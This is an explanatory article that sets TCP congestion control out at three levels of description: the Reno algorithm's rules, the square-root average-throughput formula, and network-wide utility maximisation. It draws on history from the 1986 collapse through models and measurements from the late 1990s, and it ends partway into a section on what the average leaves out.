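# Three Descriptions of TCP Congestion Control: Algorithm, Mechanism and Emergent Purpose

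## How computers share a network, and three ways to describe it

TCP congestion control adjusts how fast computers on the Internet send data, so that together they use the network's capacity without overloading it. TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, is software that runs on the two computers at the ends of a transfer, such as a web server and a laptop loading a page from it. Engineers added congestion control to TCP in the late 1980s, after traffic nearly brought parts of the network to a standstill in 1986.

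There are three ways to describe what TCP congestion control does. An engineer can list the rules in the sender's code. A modeller can give a formula for the average rate those rules produce. A theorist can describe the whole network as if it were maximising a certain quantity, although that quantity appears nowhere in the code. All three descriptions depend on a few facts about how data crosses a network.

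### Packets, queues and drops

To send a file, a computer first cuts it into packets, small bundles of data that travel separately. Each packet crosses a series of links (cables, fibres or radio channels). Routers, the machines that connect the links, read each packet's destination and forward the packet over the next link. A flow is a stream of packets from a sender to a receiver over a fixed path of links.

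Every link has a capacity, the most data it can carry per second. When packets reach a router faster than the next link can take them, they wait in a queue in the router's memory, which is finite. Conventionally, the router forwards packets in order of arrival and drops (discards) any packet that finds the queue full. *Congestion Control & Optimization* (Low, 2011) lists this arrangement as "drop-tail". A flow's loss rate, written p, is the fraction of its packets that routers drop.

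Queues delay packets well before they overflow and drop them. In a worked example from Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *TCP Congestion Control*, a 10-megabit-per-second link feeds a 2-megabit-per-second link. A 10,000-bit packet takes 1 millisecond to cross the first link and 5 milliseconds to cross the second, for a total of about 6 milliseconds if the queue between them is empty. If 100 packets are already in the queue, a new packet must wait 5 milliseconds for each of them, which raises the total to 506 milliseconds. LibreTexts' *Congestion Control* uses "congested" only for a network in which long queues persist and drops become common.

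### The window sets the rate

The receiver confirms each packet by sending back a very short packet called an acknowledgement. Johari, in *Mathematical Modeling and Control of Internet Congestion*, compares it to a postcard that a post office sends to confirm that a letter has arrived. Packets carry sequence numbers, so the sender's software can detect a missing packet from a gap in the numbers that come back, and can send the stored copy again. The time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement is the round-trip time, or RTT.

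TCP controls its sending rate indirectly, through a number called the congestion window. The window caps how many packets can be outstanding, meaning sent but not yet acknowledged. If the window is 50 and 50 packets are outstanding, the sender waits. Each acknowledgement makes room for one more packet. The official standard, *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009), counts data in bytes and adds a second cap, which the receiver announces to protect its own memory. Counting in packets is simpler, and the receiver's cap matters little when the network is the bottleneck.

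This cap fixes the rate, by an argument that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly gives in *The Mathematics of Traffic in Networks* (2008). Suppose an acknowledgement has just come in for a packet that left one RTT ago. Everything sent before that packet already has its acknowledgement, and nothing sent after it does. The outstanding packets are therefore exactly those that left during the last RTT. The sender keeps their number close to the window, so it sends one window's worth of packets per round trip:

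rate = congestion window / RTT

With a window of 50 packets and an RTT of 0.1 second, the rate is 500 packets per second.

A bigger window raises the rate only until the link is full. On a link of 1,000 packets per second with an RTT of 0.1 second, a lone flow fills the link with a window of 100 packets, the product of capacity and RTT. GÉANT, the European research network, teaches that a window larger than this product brings no further gain. If the window grows to 150, the extra 50 packets wait in the queue and add 0.05 second to the RTT, so the rate is 150 / 0.15, which is still 1,000 packets per second. Once the queue is full, the router starts dropping packets.

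### Nobody assigns the rates

The Internet has no central computer that tracks all flows and links and tells each sender how fast to go. Kelly points out in *Network routing* (1991) that even a perfectly reliable controller with enough computing power would have to send its instructions and receive its measurements through the same network, with the same delays and failures. Each sender's software therefore has to choose its own window.

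A TCP sender has very little information about the network. According to the textbook chapter *Transport and Congestion Control*, it has no direct information about link speeds, queue lengths or the other flows competing for the same links. It can use only acknowledgements, their timing and their absence. Kelly points out that the software controlling a flow has no count of the flows that share a link with it, or even of the links on its own path. Link capacities and the number of flows per link both vary by many orders of magnitude.

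A good outcome uses the whole link and splits it evenly. In an example also from Saylor Academy, two computers share a link of 2 megabits per second (Mbps). If each sends at 0.7 Mbps, the split is even but 0.6 Mbps goes unused. If one sends at 1.5 Mbps and the other at 0.5 Mbps, the link is full but the split is uneven. If each sends at 1 Mbps, the link is full and the split is even. An observer who could see the link and both senders would easily find these rates, but neither sender has that view, and the right rates change whenever a third flow starts or one of the two stops.

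Telephone networks traditionally handled overload by blocking some calls so that the accepted ones continued undisturbed, whereas TCP lets every flow in and slows them all down.

### Three descriptions of one flow

For example, a long download with an RTT of 0.1 second might share a 1,000-packet-per-second link with a similar download.

The **algorithm-level** description gives the steps that one sender's code follows from moment to moment. The code raises the window by one after each round trip without loss, from 50 to 51 to 52. When a packet is lost, the code halves the window and begins adding again. These are the rules of Reno, the classic version of TCP congestion control, without its special cases.

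**Mechanism level.** Over many of these rises and falls, the download's average rate is proportional to 1/(RTT × √p), where RTT is the round-trip time and p is the loss rate on the path. If the loss rate quadruples or the RTT doubles, the average rate halves. The formula describes one sender's average rate, but not when its window rose or fell.

The **purpose-level** description covers the whole network, including every flow and link. The flows' average rates settle as if a planner had chosen them to maximize total "utility" within the limits of the links, where a flow's utility is a number that rises with its rate. The download gets about half the link because an even split yields the largest total. Damon Wischik uses the words "as if" in *The teleology of Internet congestion control*, a set of slides that presents the three descriptions side by side, because there is no planner and no computer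 in the network calculates the total.

The idea of describing one system at several levels is much older than the Internet. Kelly uses an electrical network as an example. At the finest level, electrons move randomly through the resistors. One level up, Ohm's law and Kirchhoff's equations relate currents to voltages. Across the whole network, for a given total current, the current flows in the pattern that loses the least energy as heat, although the electrons aren't trying to save energy. In a later paper, *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* (2001), Kelly brings out a large difference between the two cases. Physicists had to discover the rules that particles follow, whereas people wrote the Internet's rules and have to discover their large-scale consequences. People can also change those rules.

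### Utility, constraints and prices

The purpose level needs three ideas from economics and optimisation theory, and one link with two flows is enough to show all of them.

Maximising a sum within constraints means choosing the option with the largest total from those that break no limit. Here, each option is a pair of rates, x₁ and x₂, in packets per second, and x₁ + x₂ may not exceed the link's capacity of 1,000. We still need to define the quantities being summed in the total.

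That is the job of the utility function, which assigns a value to each rate that a flow might get. Kelly assumes two things about it. More is always better, so the function increases. And each further packet per second adds less than the one before, so the curve bends over as it rises, which mathematicians express by calling it concave. The square root has this shape and makes for easy arithmetic, so let each flow's utility be the square root of its rate. (TCP's own curve is a different one.)

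| Rate of flow 1 | Rate of flow 2 | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| 640 | 360 | 25.3 + 19.0 = 44.3 |
| 500 | 500 | 22.4 + 22.4 = 44.7 |

The even split gives the highest total utility because the utility curve flattens as the rate rises. At 900 and 100, one packet per second more or less changes the fast flow's utility by about 0.017 and the slow flow's by about 0.05. Moving capacity from the fast flow to the slow one therefore raises the total until the rates are equal. If utility were equal to the rate, the curve would be a straight line and every split that fills the link would give the same total of 1,000. If flow 1's utility counted double, the best split would be 800 and 200, so choosing the utility functions in effect chooses the split.

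Utility in this sense need not match the value anyone gets from the connection. Johari imagines three people competing for a link between New York and London. One wants to phone his girlfriend, one to download 500 megabytes of classical music, and one to play a game against a friend. They might be willing to pay very different sums for the link, but TCP cannot take that into account.

The last idea is the price of a link, which need not involve money. It is the amount by which the best possible total would grow if the link had one more unit of capacity. With a capacity of 1,000 packets per second the best total is 44.72, and with 1,010 it is 44.94, so the price is about 0.022 per packet per second. Mathematicians call this number a Lagrange multiplier. It is above zero only when the link is full. If slower links elsewhere held both flows to 300, this link would have 400 to spare, and its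 price would be zero because adding capacity to it would not increase the total.

Prices let separate flows reach the joint optimum without information about each other. Suppose each flow pays the price for every packet per second it uses, and sends at the rate that maximizes its utility minus its payment. At a price of 0.020, that rate is 625 for each flow, and the total of 1,250 is more than the link can carry. At 0.025, the rate is 400, and a fifth of the link is idle. At about 0.0224, the rate is 500, which exactly fills the link and maximizes total utility. Low states the general result that, for any number of links and flows with concave utility functions, the rate that is best for each flow alone at the right prices is also its rate in the joint optimum.

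Packet drops at Internet routers behave rather like a price, although routers do not post prices. In Kelly's model, a link drops packets only when it is full.

### The running example

The hardest part of sharing a network is that some flows use more links than others, which can't happen with a single link. The smallest network that shows this problem has two links and three flows, and Low uses one of the same shape. Links a and b each carry 1,000 packets per second. Flow 0 crosses both links, flow 1 uses only link a, and flow 2 uses only link b. Every RTT is 0.1 second, so a rate of 500 packets per second corresponds to a window of 50 packets. All three flows always have more data to send.

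Two simplifications go with these numbers. The RTT stays at 0.1 second however long the queues get, so congestion shows up only as loss (Kelly makes the same assumption). Flow 0 has the same RTT as the others even though its path has a second link, so any difference in the rates comes from that link alone.

Writing x₀, x₁ and x₂ for the rates, the constraints are:

x₀ + x₁ ≤ 1,000 (link a)

x₀ + x₂ ≤ 1,000 (link b)

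Each packet of flow 0 takes up room on both links, room that could have carried one packet of flow 1 and one of flow 2. Favouring flow 0 therefore lowers the number of packets the network delivers, as three of the many ways to fill both links show:

| Flow 0 | Flow 1 | Flow 2 | Packets delivered per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

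The network delivers the most data when flow 0 is shut out, and a quarter less when all flows have equal rates. Several values of x₀ are defensible here, unlike with one link, where an even split seemed the obvious answer. The constraints alone do not determine which value to choose.

Flow 0 also encounters congestion on both links. If each link drops 1% of packets, flows 1 and 2 each lose 1% and flow 0 loses 1.99%. Kelly approximates the loss along a path by adding the links' loss rates when they are small. Flow 0's sender can detect only the combined loss, not how much occurred on each link. Flows 1 and 2 share no link, but they affect each other through flow 0. If flow 2 stops, link b becomes less congested and flow 0 loses fewer packets. Flow 0's sender then speeds up, leaving less capacity on link a for flow 1.

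## 1986 to 1989: the rules that senders follow

### The collapse of October 1986

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A one-megabyte file that had taken about four minutes to send would now have taken more than two days. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, calls this the first of a series of "congestion collapses". Van Jacobson of the laboratory and Mike Karels of the university investigated whether the TCP code in Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system was part of the cause, and found that it was.

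In 1986, TCP's only window was the receiver's, and a sender began by sending a full window at once. When a computer on a 10-megabit-per-second local network did this over the Arpanet, an older research network with 56-kilobit-per-second links, the first router received a burst of eight packets at about 200 times the speed of the path ahead.

Retransmission then made the overload worse. If no acknowledgement arrives before a sender's timer expires, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends a copy. The TCP specification of 1981 suggested a timer of twice the average RTT. But RTTs become longer and much more variable as a network fills up, and Jacobson expected them to vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity. He estimated that the suggested timer could handle loads of at most 30%. Above that, senders retransmitted packets that were still waiting in a queue. The copies lengthened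 the queue, which delayed more acknowledgements and caused more timers to expire. The links stayed busy, but they mostly carried duplicates. In one transfer that Jacobson recorded, the old code wasted 65% of the available bandwidth on retransmissions and sent one stretch of the file five times.

### A new packet only when an old one leaves

Jacobson's remedies all follow from a principle he called "conservation of packets". Once a connection is running steadily with a full window outstanding, the sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Acknowledgements show when that happens and also set the sender's pace. Packets come off the slowest link at regular intervals and the receiver acknowledges them at the same intervals, so the sender releases new packets at the speed of the slowest link without measuring it. Jacobson expected that if connections obeyed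 this principle, collapse would become the exception.

Jacobson then looked for the ways connections broke this principle. Some never reached a steady state because they started with a burst, so he and Karels designed a gentler opening called slow start. Others sent copies of packets that were still in the network, so they wrote a better timer, which tracks how much the RTT varies as well as its average. A revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) sets the timer to the average plus four times the typical deviation. In the remaining case, the path has too little room for everyone's windows, so the windows themselves have to change. The rule for changing them is called congestion avoidance.

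Such a rule needs a signal that the network is congested, and Jacobson chose the lost packet. On most paths, damage in transit destroyed far fewer than 1% of packets, so a missing packet probably meant a full queue. Routers already dropped packets when their queues were full, so nobody had to modify them. This mattered to Jacobson, who wrote to Raj Jain, a researcher at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), in November 1987 that he wanted something he could "deploy immediately and incrementally", without new code in hundreds of routers. Braden (1994), in *Re: Is there a log?*, reposted this email and several others by Jacobson to a mailing list.

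The rule adds a constant to the window while no packets are lost and multiplies the window by a fraction when one is. Jacobson acknowledged taking this form from Jain's group, whose scheme relied on routers to set a warning bit in passing packets. He argued that in an overloaded network, traffic left over from one moment adds to the traffic of the next, so queues grow exponentially and senders must cut back at least as fast. He argued that the window must grow more slowly because a network is easy to fill and hard to drain, and exponential growth would overshoot its capacity.

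He was less sure of the numbers. Jain's group multiplied the window by 7/8, while Jacobson halved it, on an argument he described as "handwaving": a loss on a steady connection probably means that a second connection has just started, which leaves each with half. As for adding one packet per round trip, he thought this "almost certainly too large". He was aiming for a drop rate below 1%. On the Arpanet, windows settled at 8 to 12 packets, and with additive growth the number of packets between drops is of the order of the window squared, which came out about right. (The same relation underlies the throughput formula of the 1990s.)

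To test the code, Jacobson sent four one-megabyte files at once over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes of data per second. Without congestion avoidance, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were retransmissions. One flow got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and one got 0.5, and the remaining 6 or so went to waste. With congestion avoidance, the senders retransmitted only 89 of 8,281 packets and used the whole link. The split was still uneven, with two flows at 8 kilobytes per second and two at 4.5. Jacobson traced the difference to older receiving software, which held back its acknowledgements and made the senders transmit in bursts of five to seven packets. These senders lost 1.8% of their packets, compared with 0.5% for the others.

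### Reno's rules in order

A Reno connection begins with slow start. The window starts at one packet (the 2009 standard allows two to four, depending on packet size) and grows by one packet for every acknowledgement. Each outstanding packet produces an acknowledgement, so the window doubles every round trip. This is slow only compared with sending a full window at once. Slow start continues until the window reaches a threshold, which is initially very high, or a packet is lost.

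Above the threshold, the sender switches to congestion avoidance. Each acknowledgement now increases the window by one divided by its current size in packets, so a full window of acknowledgements adds about one packet.

The sender usually discovers a loss through duplicate acknowledgements. Each acknowledgement carries the number of the next packet the receiver needs. If packet 20 is missing and packets 21, 22 and 23 arrive, the receiver responds to each with another acknowledgement carrying the number 20. One or two duplicates might mean only that packets arrived out of order, so the sender waits for three. It then resends packet 20 without waiting for the timer to expire, a step called fast retransmit.

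Fast recovery controls the window during the round trip it takes to repair a loss. The sender sets the threshold to half the number of outstanding packets and lowers the window to the threshold plus three, because the three duplicate acknowledgements indicate that three packets have left the network. It adds one more for each further duplicate, which indicates that another packet has left. When an acknowledgement of new data arrives, the sender removes these additions, leaving the window at half its size before the loss, and resumes congestion avoidance.

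Sometimes too few packets get through to produce three duplicate acknowledgments, and the timer expires. The sender again sets the threshold to half the number of outstanding packets, but this time it cuts the window to one packet and goes back to slow start. If the resent packet is also lost, the sender waits exponentially longer before each new attempt.

The following pseudocode counts in packets and leaves out the receiver's own cap:

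```
at the start:
    window = 1
    threshold = very large
    duplicates = 0

on an acknowledgement of new data:
    if duplicates >= 3:         window = threshold      # end of fast recovery
    else if window < threshold: window += 1             # slow start
    else:                       window += 1 / window    # congestion avoidance
    duplicates = 0

on a duplicate acknowledgement:
    duplicates += 1
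    if duplicates == 3:
        threshold = max(outstanding / 2, 2)
        resend the missing packet                       # fast retransmit
        window = threshold + 3                          # fast recovery
    else if duplicates > 3:
        window += 1

on a timeout:
    threshold = max(outstanding / 2, 2)
    window = 1
    duplicates = 0
    resend the missing packet
```

Suppose a flow that follows these rules has an RTT of 0.1 second and a timer of 0.4 second. The network drops one packet when the window is 64, another when it is 60, and a whole window of packets when it is 40.

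| Time (seconds) | Event | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The flow starts | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Slow start | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| 0.7 | Third duplicate; threshold becomes 32 | 35, rising to 95 |
| 0.8 | Acknowledgement of the resent packet | 32 |
| 0.9 to 3.6 | Congestion avoidance | 33, 34, … 60 |
| 3.7 | Third duplicate; threshold becomes 30 | 33, rising to 89 |
| 3.8 | Acknowledgement of the resent packet | 30 |
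| 3.9 to 4.8 | Congestion avoidance | 31, 32, … 40 |
| 5.2 | Timeout; threshold becomes 20 | 1 |
| 5.3 to 5.6 | Slow start | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| From 5.7 | Congestion avoidance | about 20, then one more per round trip |

Of the 64 packets outstanding at the loss, 63 reached the receiver. Each produced a duplicate acknowledgement that added one packet to the halved window, which therefore rose to 32 + 63 = 95. The sender still counts all 64 packets as outstanding until the gap at the front is filled, so it can send only 95 − 64 = 31 new packets during the repair. With the resent packet, that makes 32, half the old window.

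Jacobson's 1988 paper, which made congestion control famous, describes slow start, congestion avoidance and the new timer, but in its version every loss sent the window back to one packet. Fast retransmit appears there only in a list of changes, with a promise of a separate document. Fast recovery dates from an email of 30 April 1990. Jacobson had noticed that on a path with a window of 100 packets, a 1% loss rate could reduce a connection's throughput by 50 to 75%, partly because the path ran empty after each loss and took many round trips to refill. The regular swing between a full window and half a window, now considered typical of TCP, therefore came two years after the 1988 paper.

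The Internet's requirements for host computers made slow start and congestion avoidance compulsory in October 1989, before fast retransmit and fast recovery were part of the standard. Allman and colleagues specify all four algorithms together, and an update to their standard covers CUBIC, a newer rule for increasing the congestion window.

### Why two flows drift towards equal windows

Jacobson did not prove that his rule for increase and decrease was the right one. Chiu and Jain (1989) argued for it in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, using a simplified network in which several users share one bottleneck. At regular intervals, the network sends every user the same one-bit signal, either "overloaded" or "underloaded", and all users respond before the next signal.

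Suppose two flows share a link that is full when their windows add up to 100 packets. Flow 1 started earlier and has a window of 80, while flow 2 has 20. At each overload, both flows halve their windows, then add one packet per round trip for 25 round trips, until the link is full again.

| Step | Flow 1 | Flow 2 | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.74 |
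| Both add 25 | 65 | 35 | 30 | 0.92 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 | 0.92 |
| Both add 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 | 0.98 |
| Both halve | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 | 0.98 |

Halving both windows halves the gap between them, and adding the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged. A gap of 60 therefore shrinks to 30, then 15, and so on towards zero, and any other starting gap shrinks in the same way.

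The last column gives the index that Chiu and Jain use, which is the square of the windows' total divided by the product of the number of flows and the sum of the squared windows. It equals 1 when all flows have the same share and 1/n when one of n flows has everything. The index depends on the ratio of the windows, so it improves during growth (80 to 20 is a ratio of four, while 65 to 35 is less than two) and stays the same during halving. The gap between the windows shrinks during halving and stays the same during growth, but both measures describe the same convergence.

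Other rules fail this test. If both flows increase and decrease their windows by multiplication, the ratio stays at four to one. If they add and subtract fixed amounts, the gap stays at 60. *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer Part I* (Jain and Ramakrishnan, 1998), a later edition of a 1987 DEC report, gives an example with a limit of 15.5 packets. Flow 1 alternates between 14 and 15 and flow 2 between 1 and 2, so flow 1, which happened to start first, keeps roughly ten times the throughput of flow 2. Chiu and Jain prove that, among linear rules, if users know only the one-bit signal, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include an additive part. They also prove that convergence to equal shares is fastest when the increase is purely additive.

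The proof does not carry over directly to TCP. It assumes that every flow gets the same signal at the same time, but a router with a full queue drops particular packets, which may all belong to one flow. If only flow 2 loses a packet when the windows are 80 and 20, they become 80 and 10 and the gap widens. On average the windows probably still tend to converge, since flow 1 has four times as many packets in the network and a random drop is four times as likely to hit it, but this is not the paper's argument. Flows with different RTTs also add their one packet per round trip at different speeds, so growth no longer preserves the gap. Chiu and Jain listed delayed and unsynchronised feedback among the questions for further study, and warned that convergence "cannot be guaranteed" when the timing of feedback differs drastically between users.

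### What the designers were aiming at

Jacobson and Karels state more modest aims than the later mathematics might suggest. They wanted a stable network, and they meant to get it by making each connection conserve packets. Jacobson wrote that algorithms at the endpoints can keep total traffic within capacity but "cannot insure fair sharing", because only the routers, where flows meet, have enough information for that. He called work on the routers "the next big step". Twenty years later, Wischik summarised Jacobson's idea as one in which the network ends up nearly full and shared fairly if all users follow the rule. The claim about a nearly full network matches the 1988 paper well, but the claim about fairness is closer to Chiu and Jain.

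The DEC group had an explicit goal for the system as a whole. Jain and Ramakrishnan define "power" as throughput divided by response time, and they chose the settings of their scheme to maximise the power of the whole system along with fairness. For a lone flow on a link of 1,000 packets per second with an RTT of 0.1 second, a window of 50 packets gives a power of 500/0.1 = 5,000, and a window of 100 gives 1,000/0.1 = 10,000. At 150, throughput is still 1,000 but the RTT rises to 0.15 second, so power falls to about 6,700. The best window just fills the link without creating a queue, a point the group called the knee. The cliff, where queues overflow, lies well beyond it.

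TCP adopted DEC's rule but did not reach DEC's target, the knee. A sender that responds only to drops has to keep increasing its window until a queue overflows, and Jacobson acknowledged that his windows settled near the cliff instead. He hoped that changes to the routers would correct this.

Power also differs from the quantity that theorists later found. Jain and Ramakrishnan say that their definitions of efficiency and fairness treat the network as a single resource, to be shared equally among all users. The definitions therefore don't settle what rate flow 0 in the running example should get, since it uses two links where the others use one. Chiu and Jain mention a common criterion for several resources, by which users with the same bottleneck get equal shares (here, 500 packets per second for everyone), but they analyse only one bottleneck. None of these papers attaches a utility to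 a flow's rate or proposes a total that a network of many links should maximise. Frank Kelly later did both. Jacobson and Karels already cite him, but for a 1985 result about how fast retransmission timers should back off.

### Questions the code can answer

The rules determine the window at every moment, given the order in which acknowledgements arrive and timers expire. An engineer can use them to predict what a sender will do next, or to find out why it did something odd.

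At this level, small details of the code can cause problems that nobody could have found from a formula for average rates. Slow start originally added one packet to the window per acknowledgement, so a dishonest receiver can open the window faster by acknowledging parts of the same packet separately. Allman and colleagues therefore recommend counting the newly acknowledged bytes instead. Jain and Ramakrishnan describe a problem with rounding, in which two flows increase their windows by adding 1 and reduce them by multiplying by 0.8, with a limit of 15.5 packets and code that discards fractions. From 10 and 6, the windows fall to 8 and 4, then climb through 9 and 5 back to 10 and 6, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Keeping the fractions and rounding to the nearest whole packet removes the unfairness.

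The code doesn't determine a flow's average rate, however, because that also depends on how often packets go missing, and so on the other flows. Nor does it determine how a larger network divides its capacity. In the running example, each link is full when the windows of its two flows add up to 100. Suppose, as in Chiu and Jain's model, that every flow on a link halves its window when the link fills. If all three flows start with equal windows, both links fill at the same moment, every window swings between 25 and 50, and all three flows average 375 packets per second. If the links instead fill alternately, flow 0 halves its window each time either link fills, twice as often as the others. Its window swings between about 17 and 33 while theirs swing between about 33 and 67, so it averages 250 packets per second and they average 500. All the senders run the same code in both cases, and the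 difference comes entirely from the timing of the drops.

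## 1996 to 2000: the formula for average behaviour

We can calculate a flow's average rate from Reno's rules once we know how often the network drops its packets. Several researchers worked out this relation in the 1990s, some by rough calculation. Sally Floyd of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory used an approximate version in 1991. The best-known statement is in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm* (Mathis, Semke and colleagues, 1997).

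### The regular sawtooth

Suppose the network drops packets with perfect regularity, one in every 1/p. The window climbs by one packet per round trip to some maximum W, falls to W/2, and climbs again, so that its graph looks like the edge of a saw. Each tooth lasts W/2 round trips, because the window has W/2 packets to regain. The average window is 3W/4, halfway between the bottom and the top. One tooth therefore carries

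W/2 × 3W/4 = 3W²/8 packets.

The network drops one packet per tooth, so 3W²/8 equals 1/p, and W is √(8/(3p)). Three quarters of that is the average window:

average window = √(3/2) / √p ≈ 1.22 / √p

Dividing by the RTT gives the average rate, 1.22/(RTT × √p).

For example, if the window swings between 40 and 80, a tooth lasts 40 round trips and carries 40 × 60 = 2,400 packets. The loss rate is 1/2,400, or about 0.04%, and 1.22/√p comes to 60, the average window. With an RTT of 0.1 second, the flow averages 600 packets per second.

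### A balance of gains and losses

The second derivation does without the regular drops. It treats the window as a smoothly changing quantity, like the level of a fluid, and finds the size at which gains and losses cancel. Shah and Wischik, in *Principles of resource allocation in networks*, set out the balance. In each round trip the window w gains one packet. The sender also transmits w packets, of which the network drops a fraction p, and each drop costs the sender half its window. On average, then,

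change in window per round trip = 1 − (p × w) × (w/2) = 1 − pw²/2

The change is zero when

w = √2 / √p ≈ 1.41 / √p

The window tends to grow when it is below the balance point and shrink when it is above it, so it keeps returning towards that point. At a loss rate of 1/2,400, the balance point is 69 packets, compared with 60 for the sawtooth.

### Different constants, the same square root

In both derivations the window must, over a long run, gain as much as it loses. Between one drop and the next the sender transmits 1/p packets. That takes 1/p divided by the average window, in round trips, and the window gains one packet in each. The average cut has to match this gain, so

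average cut × average window = 1/p

Each cut is half the window at the time, so we can write it as some multiple k of the average window. Then k × (average window)² = 1/p, and the average window is 1/√(kp). The square root appears because a larger window meets more drops per round trip, and each drop shrinks it by more packets.

The constant depends on when the drops come. In the regular sawtooth, they always come when the window is at its peak, which is 4/3 of its average, so each cut is 2/3 of the average and the constant is √(3/2). The fluid model ignores the swings and treats every drop as coming when the window is at its average, so each cut is half the average and the constant is √2. Random drops give a constant between these two, 1.31, because they can come at any point in the climb but are more likely when the window is large and more packets are at risk. Ott, Kemperman and Mathis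 analysed this case in *Window Size Behavior in TCP/IP with Constant Loss Probability*.

Ott (2006) later proved a stronger result in *Rate of Convergence for the 'Square Root Formula' in the Internet Transmission*. If losses are independent and rare, the whole distribution of the window, multiplied by √p, hardly depends on p. Cutting the loss rate to a quarter therefore roughly doubles the window sizes throughout the distribution without changing its shape. Roughan notes in the lecture slides *TCP Congestion Controls* that the square root also appears under other models of loss.

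The square root depends on Reno's rule of adding one packet to the window each round trip. If the window grew by a fixed percentage instead, the same balance would make the average proportional to 1/p.

Many receivers also acknowledge only every second packet, which makes the window grow half as fast and divides each constant by √2, so 1.22 becomes 0.87 and 1.31 becomes 0.93. Mathis and colleagues therefore suggest 1/(RTT × √p) as a simple upper limit on a flow's throughput in practice.

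### What loss and distance do to a flow

With an RTT of 0.1 second, the sawtooth formula gives 387 packets per second at a loss rate of 0.1% and 194 at 0.4%. Quadrupling the loss rate halves the sending rate because a sawtooth of half the height has half as many round trips per tooth and half as many packets per round trip, so it carries a quarter of the packets between drops.

At a given loss rate, the formula makes a flow's average throughput inversely proportional to its RTT. Suppose two flows with RTTs of 50 and 200 milliseconds share a link of 1,000 packets per second and lose the same fraction of their packets. The formula gives both an average window of 40 packets, but the first flow sends its 40 packets four times as often, so it gets 800 packets per second and the other gets 200. Reno's code has no rule that favours short paths, but both senders add one packet to their windows per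 round trip, and the one with the shorter RTT completes more round trips in the same time.

Mathis and colleagues suspected that the Internet already implicitly shared its capacity by equalising windows rather than rates. Queues reduce the resulting bias towards connections with shorter RTTs. If a long queue adds 100 milliseconds to both paths, the RTTs become 150 and 300 milliseconds, and the split becomes 667 and 333.

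### Simulations and real transfers

To test the formula, Mathis and colleagues first simulated a link that dropped packets at random and never built up a queue. They varied the loss rate from 0.003% to 30% and the one-way delay from 3 to 300 milliseconds, so the predicted rates covered nearly five orders of magnitude. Below 1% loss, the simulated rates stayed close to the formula. By 10%, timeouts had become significant, and many flows were slower than predicted.

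They then left out every run with a timeout and fitted the constant to the rest. For Reno it came to 1.33, or 0.94 with a receiver that acknowledged every second packet, against theoretical values of 1.31 and 0.93. When they let the power of p vary as well, the best fit was about −0.52 instead of −0.5. They attributed the small difference to simplifications such as ignoring the code's rounding. In simulations with a queue, the formula fitted well with the RTT that the connection measured but badly with the RTT of the empty path.

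Results from the real Internet were messier than those from the simulator. They came from 100-second transfers to two sites, run about once an hour to each site over ten days. For the first site, the formula fitted fairly well, with a constant of 0.70, about 25% lower than in the simulator. Results for the second site were more scattered. Short outages there destroyed whole windows of packets and caused timeouts. The RTT also sometimes averaged one second, so a transfer might include only two or three teeth of the sawtooth, too few to measure a loss rate reliably.

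### Adding timeouts

In *Modeling TCP Throughput* (1998), Padhye, Firoiu and colleagues extended the formula to cover timeouts and the receiver's cap on the window. They assumed that once a full queue drops one packet, it also drops every packet behind it in the same round trip. If the window is small, too few packets then often survive to produce three duplicate acknowledgements. They found that a loss leads to a timeout with a probability of roughly three divided by the window, and always does if the window is three packets or less.

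If the receiver acknowledges every packet, their approximate formula is

rate ≈ 1 / [ RTT × √(2p/3) + T × min(1, 3√(3p/8)) × p × (1 + 32p²) ]

where T is the length of the retransmission timer. If this exceeds the receiver's cap divided by the RTT, the cap sets the rate instead. The expression in square brackets is the average time the sender takes per packet. Its first term is the sawtooth formula turned upside down. The second adds the time spent waiting for timers: the loss rate, times the chance that a loss ends in a timeout, times the length of the wait, with a last factor for timers that expire repeatedly and double each time.

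With an RTT of 0.1 second and a timer of 0.4 second, the two formulas give these rates in packets per second:

| Loss rate | Without timeouts | With timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 387 | 384 |
| 1% | 122 | 112 |
| 10% | 39 | 18 |

To test the model, Padhye and colleagues recorded traffic between 18 computers in the United States and Europe during 1997 and early 1998. They used 24 transfers of one hour each and 13 sets of a hundred 100-second transfers. Timeouts made up the majority or a large share of the loss signals in every trace. In one of the hour-long transfers, only 43 of 1,422 loss signals were triple duplicates. Loss rates above 5% were common, and at those rates the formula without timeouts predicted far higher sending rates than the flows achieved. The extended formula, which includes timeouts, came closer in most cases, though not all.

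The year before, Mathis and colleagues had fitted their constants to simulated runs without timeouts. Their close fits show that the square-root formula describes congestion avoidance well, but not that a typical Reno flow of the 1990s spent most of its time in that phase, and the traces suggest that many did not.

Both formulas failed for a receiver behind a 28.8-kilobit modem. They assume that the RTT does not depend on the flow's own window. On most of the other paths, the correlation between RTT and window size was between −0.1 and +0.1, but on the modem line it reached 0.97. Padhye and colleagues guessed that the slow line had its own queue, so each packet added to the window waited there and lengthened the RTT.

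### What the average leaves out

The formula leaves out the exact timing of packets, which can still matter a great deal because it affects the loss rate.

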